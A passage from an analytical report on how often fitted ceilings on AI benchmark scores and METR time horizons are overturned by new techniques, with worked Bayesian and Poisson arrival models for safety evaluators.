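Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling in words, but it is twice the curve's height at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint and had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If the curve passed close to GPT-5, its height at the midpoint was less than that, so the ceiling was less than about four and a half hours.

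The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The units must be squared minutes, given the size of the horizons, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues themselves call such comparisons unfair. They chose the S-curve's parameters to minimise this error, while METR had minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential, and both errors were calculated on data used in the fitting.

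How the error is measured matters because horizons range from seconds to hours. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% adds about 190 to the sum of squared errors in minutes, while missing a two-minute horizon by 10% adds only 0.04. The two misses would count equally on a logarithmic scale, but because the errors were measured in minutes, the S-curve was fitted almost entirely to the last few models. Its close fit is therefore little evidence about the six-year trend.

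Ge and colleagues' own results show how much the fitting procedure matters:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two S-curves multiplied | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two flexible curves (splines) multiplied | 512 |
| Two exponentials multiplied | 2,875 |

The model with two exponentials includes a plain exponential as a special case, so it could have fitted at least as well as METR's model if it had been fitted by the same criterion. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues estimated the model from success and failure on individual tasks, then measured its error in minutes. Since this comparison can give such different errors to two versions of exponential growth, it is weak evidence about whether growth is exponential.

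### Why stacked S-curves flatten

The more interesting part of the paper is an explanation of how a series of plateaus can look like exponential growth. Ge and colleagues suggest that the underlying models, before any reasoning training, improved quickly and then levelled off, and that reasoning took over as a separate source of progress. They write the horizon as

h = γ1 × b(d) × (1 + γ2 × r(d))

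where b is the ability of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Both are S-curves in the release date. The parts multiply because reasoning is of little use without a good base model and makes a good one much better. The fitted midpoint for base models was 21 November 2024, and for reasoning it was 6 June 2026, four months after the paper.

Their theorem covers a simplified version in which k technologies have midpoints spaced α apart, with α at least 2:

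f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Before time 0, f grows roughly as e^(kx). Between the first and last midpoints it keeps rising, approximately as

exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

After the last midpoint it stays between 1/4 and 1.

When quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. Each of these S-curves grows at a rate of 1 − σ(x − iα), which is close to 1 well before its midpoint and close to 0 well after it, so the total growth rate is roughly the number of technologies that have not yet levelled off. With three technologies whose midpoints fall at times 4, 8 and 12, the growth rate is about 3 at time 0, 2 at time 6, 1 at time 10 and 0.02 at time 16. On a logarithmic chart with noisy data, the early steps of this slowdown could look like a straight line.

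The theorem shows that such a mechanism is possible, but not that AI is about to plateau. The plateau follows from the assumption that there are only k technologies. Each factor is at most 1, so the product is too. The simplified version also can't describe the acceleration that Epoch AI found. In it, every technology, including those still to come, adds to growth from the beginning, so the growth rate can only fall.

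The version fitted to the data handles this better. Reasoning has no effect until the first reasoning model appears, and can then speed up growth. The ceiling is γ1 × (1 + γ2). A third technology would multiply it by a further factor, which nobody can estimate from horizons measured before that technology appears.

Ge and colleagues say that progress in their model levels off unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave people who know the field to judge how likely that is. They also call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile existing forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

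Sometimes a plateau lasts because no new technology follows. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how the airspeed record rose through several generations of engines, each of which improved and then reached its limit. The last record, about 3,500 kilometres per hour, has stood because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. But the same post ranks Ge and colleagues' forecast first in a list of plateaus that people predicted too early, ahead of repeated official forecasts that solar power's growth was about to level off.

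### The horizons measured afterwards

The first evidence against the plateau forecast appeared on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, when METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart. The preprint's list of models does not include it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about five hours, which is above the single S-curve's ceiling. This evidence was not yet decisive, because METR's first interval for the model ran from under 2 hours to over 20.

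METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date. Cotra, who works at METR, puts the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower bound is above the ceiling of about four and a half hours.

The seven-month exponential was also too low. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes, it gives about 4 hours for February 2026. The model with two S-curves gives nearly the same values as METR's exponential for dates until July 2026, so the February result counts against both about equally. In January, Cotra had allowed for some acceleration, with a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March she thought those forecasts were much too conservative.

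By May, METR's test was running out of hard tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, added tasks in November that would take people far longer. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

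A work week is about 40 hours. The old seven-month doubling would have given about 11 hours by that date. The model with two S-curves should have given less, because its reasoning curve had passed its midpoint in June, and after the midpoint the monthly gains shrink. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, each month's gain is about 20% larger than the last.

For the version they prepared for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ge and colleagues changed the title from a question to a statement, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. They still claim in the abstract that the midpoint has already passed, and they now also call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

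### How far the horizons can be trusted

Measurement error could in principle explain the miss, because the longest horizons are the least certain. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Those estimates affect exactly the models that passed the forecast ceiling.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much this matters. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all the horizons equally would move the fitted ceiling along with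 the later measurements, so it could not make the forecast correct. A bias that grows with task length could. ErnestScribbler notes that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would create such a bias, and that the public data can't rule this out.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens the case for reading the chart as simple exponential growth in ability, but it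 doesn't support the forecast of a plateau, because horizons kept rising quickly through the harder range.

A stronger objection is that METR's tasks don't represent most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% chance of success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied.

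METR's November results support the same conclusion. None of the evaluations that AI models designed for METR's researchers was useful to them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models came closer to being useful. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" on a kind of task where models a year earlier were clearly below it.

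These findings limit what anyone can conclude about jobs or research from the time horizons. They do not change the outcome of this forecast, because Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to METR's measure and the later results used an extended version of that measure. Their paper was right to warn against extending the exponential to everything AI does. However, neither slower growth on messy work nor a difference in level between two kinds of task is evidence that either kind has reached a ceiling.

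### New technique or fragile fit

A fragile fit is enough to explain why the single S-curve missed. Its ceiling was at most about twice GPT-5's horizon, which is what a logistic fit tends to produce when growth has barely begun to slow. Even the old seven-month trend would have taken the horizon from GPT-5's level past four and a half hours by March 2026, a month after the preprint, so the forecast could fail without a breakthrough.

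METR warns on its page that logistic fits to early data can give "wildly different asymptotes", and it considered the logistic a poor fit because it had seen no sign of slowing. The lack of visible slowing is not conclusive, since the stacked S-curves show that a trend can look straight even when it contains a series of slowdowns.

Changes in technique may still account for part of the speed. METR chooses a suitable agent program for each model, so its chart has never held the technique fixed. The models that passed the ceiling also came out around the time AISI and Irregular began to see models make productive use of much larger token budgets. Companies don't publish enough about their training to show how much of the speed came from new techniques and how much from greater use of existing ones. No single publicly known change between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 was as distinct as the arrival of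 reasoning models in 2024.

Whether the forecast from the model with two S-curves failed depends on what counts as a breakthrough. If training agents to work for days is a further stage of reasoning, the continued growth after June 2026 contradicts the fitted midpoint. If it is a new technology, the forecast's condition was never met, so the forecast has not been tested. Ge and colleagues did not say in advance how to tell the two cases apart. To make a conditional ceiling testable, a forecaster would have to name the techniques it covers before the next results arrive.

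## How often forecast ceilings are overturned, and by how much

The forecasts in the last section are well known because later results passed them. An evaluator who has just fitted a ceiling needs to know the base rate, which is the share of all such ceilings that a new technique overturns within, say, a year. Estimating it requires counting the plateaus that lasted too, and people rarely write about those.

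### What to count

A suitable unit for counting is a single forecast that gives a fitted limit for a model or class of models on a benchmark with a given technique, recorded on a known date. Researchers then follow every forecast for the same length of time. If new techniques have a steady 3% chance of overturning a ceiling each month, about 31% of ceilings will be overturned within a year and 84% within five years, so a list that mixes one-year and five-year cases has no single rate.

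A ceiling should count as overturned only if a new technique scores above it by more than the forecast's interval and the noise of the test. If the old technique passes its own ceiling with more tokens, the fit was wrong, which is a separate kind of failure.

A single high score should not be enough to count a forecast ceiling as overturned. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model that scored 48% on hard mathematics problems, when the next best version scored 8%. An isolated high score like this can come from leaked answers or from training aimed at the benchmark, whereas several teams usually reproduce an improvement that works broadly. The best score also tends to rise as people test more models, even if no one has improved anything.

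The denominator of the overturn rate has to include every forecast, whether or not it held. A ceiling that held while people ignored the benchmark is weaker evidence that the forecast was right than one that held despite serious attempts to beat it.

Estimates based on famous episodes overstate how often forecast ceilings are overturned. Suppose evaluators forecast 200 ceilings and new techniques overturn 20 of them within a year, a rate of 10%. If people write about 80% of the overturned forecasts and 5% of the others, a reader will find 16 ceilings that fell and 9 that held, and will estimate a rate of 64%. The four cases in the last section are even less useful for estimating the rate, because only one had a fitted ceiling.

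### Six benchmarks followed over time

Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve for every benchmark on the Open LLM Leaderboard and reported the result for each, so their study is the nearest thing to an unselected sample. The leaderboard listed scores for thousands of models with downloadable weights. Many were versions of the same few dozen base models that different people had trained further, so the scores show what many teams could get from similar starting points.

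For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues plotted scores against the compute used to pre-train the base model and fitted a log-sigmoid curve to the upper edge of the points. The fit penalised a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below it, so about 98% of the models lie under the curve. They call this curve a capability boundary, and preferred it to the single best score because it depends less on lucky or contaminated results.

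The horizontal axis here is the compute used to train the base model, not elicitation effort, and the technique is the whole range of post-training practice at the time. Better post-training can raise the boundary at a given level of compute, but so can better pre-training data, and the boundary does not distinguish their effects.

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, one ending in June 2024 and then one for each quarter through March 2025. They fitted the boundary on one period and tested it on the next. If nothing had changed, about 2% of the new models should have scored above it. The table gives the test results and the boundary at 10^24 operations of pre-training compute, fitted to all periods together.

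| Benchmark | Content | Boundary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56.3% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Moved up somewhat |
| MATH Lvl 5 | Hardest problems in MATH | 53.9% | Moved up |

"Stable" means the share of models under the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. This standard allows up to 4% of new models to score above the boundary, twice the expected share. On MATH Lvl 5 and, to a lesser extent, IFEval, too many new models scored above it, especially in the first test.

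In a second check over a longer period, Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 models that were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and were not on the leaderboard. The boundaries fitted to the leaderboard stayed above the best scores on most benchmarks. MATH Lvl 5 was again the main exception, and the advance on it came mostly from base models with a lot of pre-training compute.

They also fitted a boundary by model size and date, which shows roughly how far scores moved. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on MATH Lvl 5 rose from 3% at the earliest date in the data to 94% at the latest. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, although that benchmark had looked stable from one quarter to the next. Part of both gains probably came from companies training models of a given size on more data, which the compute-based boundary takes into account.

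Leaked answers could explain part of the rise in mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage on a different test, the AIME 2025 competition, by checking whether models released after the competition did better on it than their scores on older problems would predict. Across 90 models, they found no clear sign of leakage but could not rule out a modest effect.

A safety evaluator needs a harder test than this one. The quarterly comparisons covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so they did not test the curves' upper limits. Zhang and colleagues also ran the newly tested models through the leaderboard's standard procedure, which made the scores comparable but meant that nobody could raise a score by adding a search tool or a better agent program. The stable boundaries therefore provide little evidence about the effect of techniques that people apply after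 training.

How often scores exceed forecast boundaries also depends on the choice of benchmarks. On an older version of the leaderboard, scores on several benchmarks, including GSM8K, rose sharply between the first and second periods, and all six benchmarks had saturated by the third. Later scores would have exceeded several boundaries forecast in the first period, but probably not those forecast in the third, because there was so little room left to improve.

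### From two in six to a rate

Two of the six boundaries moved. With so few cases, a common estimate adds half a case to each outcome:

(2 + 0.5) / (6 + 1) = 0.36

This figure is the mean of a Bayesian estimate that starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known about a proportion beforehand. The estimate's 95% interval runs from about 8% to 71%. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses no prior, runs from about 4% to 78%.

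Even the wider interval is too narrow, because it treats the benchmarks as six independent cases. All six benchmarks test the same models, and a better training recipe can raise several scores at once. Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores, and only one of them clearly rose with compute. If the six benchmarks provide only as much information as three independent ones, and one of those three moved, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 1% to 91%.

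The results for all six benchmarks also come from the same nine months, so they provide little evidence about how often ceilings are overturned. A technique as broad as reasoning training could move many benchmarks in one quarter, after several quarters in which few of them moved.

The 36% can't be used directly as an annual rate because it covers July 2024 to March 2025, and Zhang and colleagues refitted the boundaries each quarter. Counting each benchmark once per quarter gives 18 cases. If only MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval in the first test count as overturned, the estimate is 2.5/19, or 13% per quarter. If MATH Lvl 5 counts in all three tests, because its boundary kept advancing, the estimate is 4.5/19, or 24%. At these rates, 43% or 66% of boundaries would be overturned over four independent quarters. Both annual figures are probably too high, because they assume that every benchmark is equally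 likely to move, but one benchmark may account for most of the movement in the data.

### How large the gains are

Researchers often publish scores with and without a new technique, so its size is easier to study than its frequency. But the scores come from different benchmarks, and ten points on one test may be much harder to gain than ten points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues dealt with this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* by converting each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it:

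compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model. C′ is the compute needed to train a model that does as well without the technique as the original does with it. A gain of 5 means the technique helps as much on that benchmark as training with five times the compute.

On GSM8K, a verifier let a GPT-3 model with about 6.7 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter one. Both models had trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size. The verifier therefore improved performance more than a roughly 26-fold increase in training compute (175/6.7) did. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but answering a question took about 200 times as much compute as before, because the model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier read every one.

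Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and some were above 20. The gain from a single technique could vary enormously between tasks:

| Technique | Where it helped more | Where it helped less |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on language understanding | About 2 on two other benchmarks |
| Training to use tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics | No significant gain on translation |
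| Training on cleaned scientific text | Over 67 on hard mathematics | About 5 on easier mathematics and science |
| Training on human instructions and preferences | Over 3,900 on following instructions | None on many language benchmarks |

A large number in this table can mean that the technique is powerful or that extra training compute hardly helps on that benchmark. In another case from the survey, researchers trained a verifier to judge each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer, and the score rose by 8 points. On the same test, about 200 times as much training compute had raised the score by 20 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the step-by-step verifier has a gain of 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the extra compute had added only 10 points, the same 8-point improvement would have been a gain of 200^(8/10), or about 69.

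Near a ceiling, this effect makes the unit useless. In an invented example, scores follow a log-sigmoid in training compute that starts at zero, with a ceiling of 60% and B = 1, and a model scores 50%. A technique that raises the score to 55% has a gain of 2.2, and one that raises it to 59% has a gain of about 12. A technique that raises it to 61% has no finite gain, because no amount of compute alone would reach that score. The measure works for techniques that save compute but fails for those that overturn the ceiling of the compute curve, so for the latter an evaluator also has to report the difference in points.

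Gains from several techniques do not simply multiply. If they did, ten techniques with a gain of 5 each would together be equivalent to almost ten million times the training compute, which is implausible. Two techniques may correct the same mistakes, so the second has fewer left to correct. For example, a majority vote and a trained verifier can both discard a solution with an arithmetic error. The combined gain can also be larger than the separate gains suggest, when one technique works only after another has made the model good enough to use it.

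AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, illustrates the first problem. Its developers added six techniques one after another to a model with about a billion parameters. The share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the six additions slightly lowered the score, and the whole set had a gain of about 6. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish as people combine techniques for the same task, but found too few studies reporting both separate and combined results to measure this.

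Their estimates are probably too high. Researchers tend to publish on benchmarks where their technique does well, and in some comparisons the larger model had trained on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. Davidson and colleagues found a smaller gain from written-out reasoning when they recalculated it using data from newer models. But many of the figures are only lower bounds, because the enhanced small model beat the largest model available for comparison.

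The survey dates from 2023, and companies now train some of these techniques into their models, so a current model's test score already includes part of the gain. An evaluator can't apply the factor of 9 for written-out reasoning to a model that reasons in writing by default. New techniques still produce large gains, such as the 37 points that the adapter added on ARC-AGI-3, but that case is famous because the gain was so large.

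### Jumps in other technologies

AI has a short history, so older technologies are a useful check on the rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) collected 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the length of bridges, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. It extended each past trend and measured how many years early a new record arrived. For example, if a quantity stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, a record of 800 five years later would be 95 years early, because the old trend would have taken 100 years to reach it.

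Of the 38 trends, 20 (53%) had at least one jump equivalent to more than ten years of progress. Twelve (32%) had a jump of more than a hundred years that also broke clearly with the earlier trend. In 1987, for example, a new superconducting material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by the equivalent of 140 years of progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and afterwards rose by 5.7, so a forecaster who extended the old trend would have underestimated both the temperature and its rate of increase.

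These percentages are too high for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) says the cases are heavily skewed towards large jumps because the researchers were looking for them. A separate count in *a prior for technological discontinuities* found a big jump in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. It includes a guess that only a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for large, clear breaks, leaving 4 of 50, or 8%. The two estimates therefore differ by a factor of four, though they measure much the same thing.

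Neither figure is an annual rate. The 32% is the share of trends with a large, clear jump at any point in the history examined, which for some trends is thousands of years. AI Impacts found an average of about 0.001 such jumps per year per trend, and 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. The annual rate would be far too low for AI benchmarks, because people publish new techniques every month and results can exceed a forecast ceiling without a century's worth of progress.

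Jumps of more than ten years were also more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building (13 of 16), than in trends closer to a product's whole purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day (2 of 6). A benchmark score is arguably more like a single feature, since developers can aim at it directly. But the two AI trends in the collection had no jump of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, although the trend before AlexNet covered only two years.

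A jump is also different from an overturned ceiling. AI Impacts extended trends that were still rising, so most of its cases don't involve a forecast plateau. A series of small improvements can raise performance far above a forecast ceiling without any single jump large enough to count.

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) studied 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 years of data in total. It proposed a model called Step And Wait, in which performance stays flat for a while, rises suddenly, then goes flat again. The model predicted better than the smooth S-curves that forecasters traditionally use, including the Gompertz curve. Technologies with long average waits also continued to have large steps, so a long flat stretch was no sign that the next improvement would be small.

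An apparent ceiling can hold for many years before it is overturned, as one did in lighting. According to Sood and Tellis, gas-discharge lamps stagnated and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a substantial improvement put gas discharge ahead again. Someone who followed the plateau for ten years rather than 25 would have missed this reversal and recorded that the ceiling held.

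These studies support the idea that plateaus often end, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens in AI. Sood and colleagues counted improvements within a technology and did not check whether earlier ceiling forecasts held. Their data also cover years and decades, while an evaluator may need a forecast for the next six months.

### What the rate depends on

The clearest pattern in the leaderboard data is that post-training raised scores most on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval, the two benchmarks whose boundaries moved. On MMLU-Pro, base models were already close to the boundary. A single rate for all benchmarks would hide this difference. A plausible explanation is that post-training mainly improves how a model uses what it has learned, while performance on a knowledge test also depends on what the model learned in pre-training. An evaluator can look for this pattern in advance by comparing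 a base model with its best post-trained versions. A wide gap shows that the task responds to the techniques people are working on.

That explanation applies to tests taken without outside help. A search tool can supply facts that a model never learned, and the survey found some of its larger gains from tools on factual questions. A model may stay below the forecast ceiling on a knowledge test after a new training recipe, but exceed it once connected to a database.

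Automatic checking probably also raises the rate at which forecast ceilings are overturned. If a program can tell whether an answer is right, developers can train on the result, and users can make many attempts and keep one that works. Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up mainly on mathematics and programming fits this. But checking alone can't explain the leaderboard results, because a program scored all six benchmarks and four of them stayed stable. Checking matters more when people can use it during training or while the model works than when they use it only for scoring.

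A ceiling fitted to scores from a weak technique is easier to overturn than one fitted after several teams have tried to improve the score. A ceiling of 97% will usually hold, because any technique has little room to improve on it.

The evidence is consistent with roughly 10% to 70% of forecast ceilings being overturned within a year on benchmarks where people are actively trying to raise scores. The lower figure matches the estimate from the four stable benchmarks alone, (0 + 0.5)/(4 + 1) = 10%. The upper figure is close to the top of the Jeffreys interval for all six benchmarks and to the higher of the two annual estimates. This range is a judgement rather than a confidence interval, and it is based mostly on one leaderboard.

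The leaderboard data include newly pre-trained models, which would make the rate of overturned ceilings too high for a safety evaluator studying a single model that has already been released. The data also leave out new tools and agent programs, which would make the rate too low. An evaluator might start with an estimate near one third and raise it for a programming or hacking task with automatic checks, a weak initial technique and plenty of room above the current score. For a knowledge test that allows no tools, an estimate near 10% is easier to defend.

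## Putting future techniques into the forecast: wider priors and arrival models

An evaluator usually needs a more specific forecast than the base rate of overturned ceilings, such as the chance that somebody will get this model above 60% in the next six months. The evaluator can widen the prior on the ceiling, so that the forecast allows for values much higher than the fitted value, or model the arrival of new techniques by estimating how often they appear and how much they raise the score.

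### Wider priors on the ceiling

The simplest wide prior uses only the current level, y. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a forecaster who knows nothing else about the ceiling, L, can give it a Pareto distribution. In its simplest form,

P(L > x) = y/x

There is then a 50% chance that the ceiling is more than twice the current level, and a 10% chance that it is more than ten times as high. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values keep a noticeable probability. For GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, it gives a 19% chance of a ceiling above 12 hours and a 6% chance of one above 40 hours. The single S-curve of Ge and colleagues had a ceiling of less than four and a half hours.

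For a percentage score, the tail has to stop at 100%. If a model now scores 30%, this cutoff lowers the median ceiling from 60% to 46% and the chance of a ceiling above 60% from 50% to 29%.

Early logistic fits give ceiling estimates near the same median, and the true ceilings are often far higher. Sandberg and colleagues sensibly advise reading such estimates as lower bounds, but a lower bound gives a safety evaluator no upper limit to plan for.

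*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) recommends a partial correction. Modis had fitted at least 15,000 logistic curves over 22 years, and he reports that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow. Noisier data make this worse. He therefore runs several fits and keeps the highest ceiling "within reason", which usually comes from the fit that gives the most weight to recent data.

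Even with this correction, Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replies that the miss was within the expected error. In his simulations with Alain Debecker, data covering half of an S-curve, with 10% noise on each point, gave a ceiling accurate to within about 20% at 95% confidence. For a fitted ceiling of 60%, the true ceiling could then be anywhere from 48% to 72%. Keeping the highest fit corrects a known bias, but it doesn't give the probability that the true ceiling is higher still.

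A forecaster can also combine several formulas, as Meade and Islam did. In a Bayesian average, each formula starts with a weight, which the forecaster multiplies by the probability that the formula gave to the observed scores. When the formulas fit equally well, as they often do early on, the weights barely change. The three invented curves from the start of this report all pass through 35% at one million tokens, but at 100 million tokens they predict 59.5%, 60% and 92.6%. With equal weights the average is 71%, a score that none of them predicts. Reporting a two-thirds chance of a score of about 60% and a one-third chance of a score of about 93% is more useful.

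### Where the extra width has to go

All these corrections apply to the ceiling of one technique, and enough data from that technique will outweigh them. In the earlier invented example, five scores gave an estimate of 40% for technique 1's ceiling, with a standard error of one point. Suppose the evaluator had started with a normal prior centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives a 31% chance of a ceiling above 60%. After the five scores, the estimate is 40.02% with a standard deviation of one point, and the chance of a ceiling above 60% is almost zero. Making the prior ten times wider only moves the estimate closer to 40%.

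A heavy-tailed prior doesn't keep the forecast wide either. Under the Pareto prior, a ceiling of 60% is 0.44 times as likely as one of 40%. But 60% is 20 standard errors from the fitted value, so the scores multiply that ratio by roughly 10^−87. The true factor is less extreme, because real noise has fatter tails than this calculation allows for and the formula may be wrong, but it would still remove most of the extra width.

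This is the right result for technique 1, because the scores really do show where it levels off. The width has to go on a separate quantity, the gain from future techniques:

best ceiling = A1 + G

G is zero if no better technique arrives in time. As explained earlier, technique 1's scores don't change the prior on G unless the evaluator links the two.

The tail of that prior matters a lot. Suppose the smallest gain worth counting is 2 points, and half of all gains exceed 4. Then 10% of gains exceed 20 points under a Pareto tail, but only 0.2% do under an exponential tail, which shrinks much faster. Ten past gains that all stayed below 20 points would hardly settle which tail is right, because a Pareto tail produces such a run 35% of the time. A single very large gain would be much more informative. The 37 points that the adapter added on ARC-AGI-3 would be about a 1-in-20 event under the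 Pareto tail and about 1 in 185,000 under the exponential one.

Modis's account of what S-curve forecasts cover leads to the same conclusion. When he presented forecasts to marketers, they asked what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product. He asked how often that had happened during the period the data covered, and they always answered "many times", so the forecast already allowed for such launches. In the same way, a chart of the best score by date includes the effects of past techniques, while a returns curve doesn't.

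### Techniques as random arrivals

An arrival model gives G a structure. Suppose new techniques arrive at random at an average rate of λ (lambda) per year, and that one arrival doesn't change the chance of the next. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. Suppose also that each new technique has a probability q of passing the threshold. Over T years, the chance of exactly k arrivals is e^(−λT)(λT)^k/k!, and the chance that all k fall short is (1 − q)^k. Multiplying the two and adding up over every k gives e^(−λTq), so the chance that at least one technique passes is

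P = 1 − e^(−λTq)

In the invented example, the new technique's ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere from 40% to 90%, so q = 0.6 for a threshold of 60%. With λ = 0.7 a year and a period of six months, λTq = 0.21 and P = 19%. The earlier calculation gave 18%, because it allowed for only one arrival. If λ doubles to 1.4, P rises to 34%.

The rate can change over time. If it starts at 0.7 a year and grows steadily, doubling within a year, the expected number of arrivals in the first six months is 0.42 instead of 0.35, and P is 22%.

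Only the product λq matters, so evaluators don't have to agree on what counts as a new technique. One who includes minor changes to the prompt might count ten times as many arrivals, but if none of the extra ones could pass the threshold, q falls to a tenth and P stays the same.

An evaluator with no count of arrivals can estimate the arrival rate, λ, from the share of ceilings overturned each year. The starting estimate of one third implies a λ of about 0.41, since every new technique in this example beats the old ceiling. The chance of passing 60% within six months is then 11%. The wider range of 10% to 70% of ceilings overturned a year puts that chance between 3% and 30%.

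### When the rate is uncertain

People usually have only a few past arrivals from which to estimate λ. A gamma distribution is a convenient prior for it:

p(λ) ∝ λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

Here a acts like a number of arrivals and b like a number of years, and the mean is a/b. After observing n arrivals in S years, the forecaster adds n to a and S to b. Averaging over every possible rate then gives

P = 1 − (b/(b + qT))^a

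with the updated values of a and b. The table starts from the Jeffreys prior, for which a = 0.5 and b = 0, and keeps q = 0.6 and a period of six months.

| Past arrivals | Mean rate per year | 95% interval for the rate | Chance of passing 60% | Chance at the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in 1 year | 0.50 | 0.0–2.5 | 12% | 0–53% |
| None in 5 years | 0.10 | 0.0–0.5 | 3% | 0–14% |
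| 3 in 5 years | 0.70 | 0.17–1.6 | 18% | 5–38% |
| 35 in 50 years | 0.71 | 0.50–0.96 | 19% | 14–25% |

Three arrivals in five years leave the rate uncertain by a factor of more than nine. No AI benchmark has 50 years of data, but an evaluator could pool ten benchmarks with five years each. Pooling works only if the benchmarks share a rate and are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for the six leaderboard benchmarks.

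The uncertainty hardly changes a single forecast, since 18% and 19% are nearly the same. It matters more when an evaluator forecasts many benchmarks at once. If the same unknown rate applies to 20 benchmarks, the expected number that pass their thresholds could be as low as one or as high as eight.

In the example with three arrivals in five years, the full forecast gives a 72% chance that no new technique arrives and the best ceiling stays near 40%. It gives an 18% chance that the best ceiling passes 60% and a 7% chance that it passes 80%. The upper end of the range, which the ceiling has a 5% chance of exceeding, is 83%, compared with 42% for the interval around technique 1's ceiling.

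*postshock* (Wang and Eck, 2026) describes a precedent from economics. In a 2006 paper, Pesaran and colleagues modelled how often structural breaks occur, how long each period between them lasts and how large the changes are. They then averaged their forecast over the breaks that might still come.

### Records among independent draws

The arrival model still needs a value for q. If the threshold is the best ceiling so far, and each technique's ceiling is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, we can calculate q without knowing that distribution. After n techniques, the next has a 1/(n + 1) chance of beating them all, because the highest of n + 1 draws is equally likely to be in any position. By the same reasoning, the chance that at least one of the next m techniques beats all of the first n is m/(n + m). After four techniques, the next has a 20% chance of setting a record, and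 there is a 50% chance that at least one of the next four will.

Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, derives the first rule from an integral:

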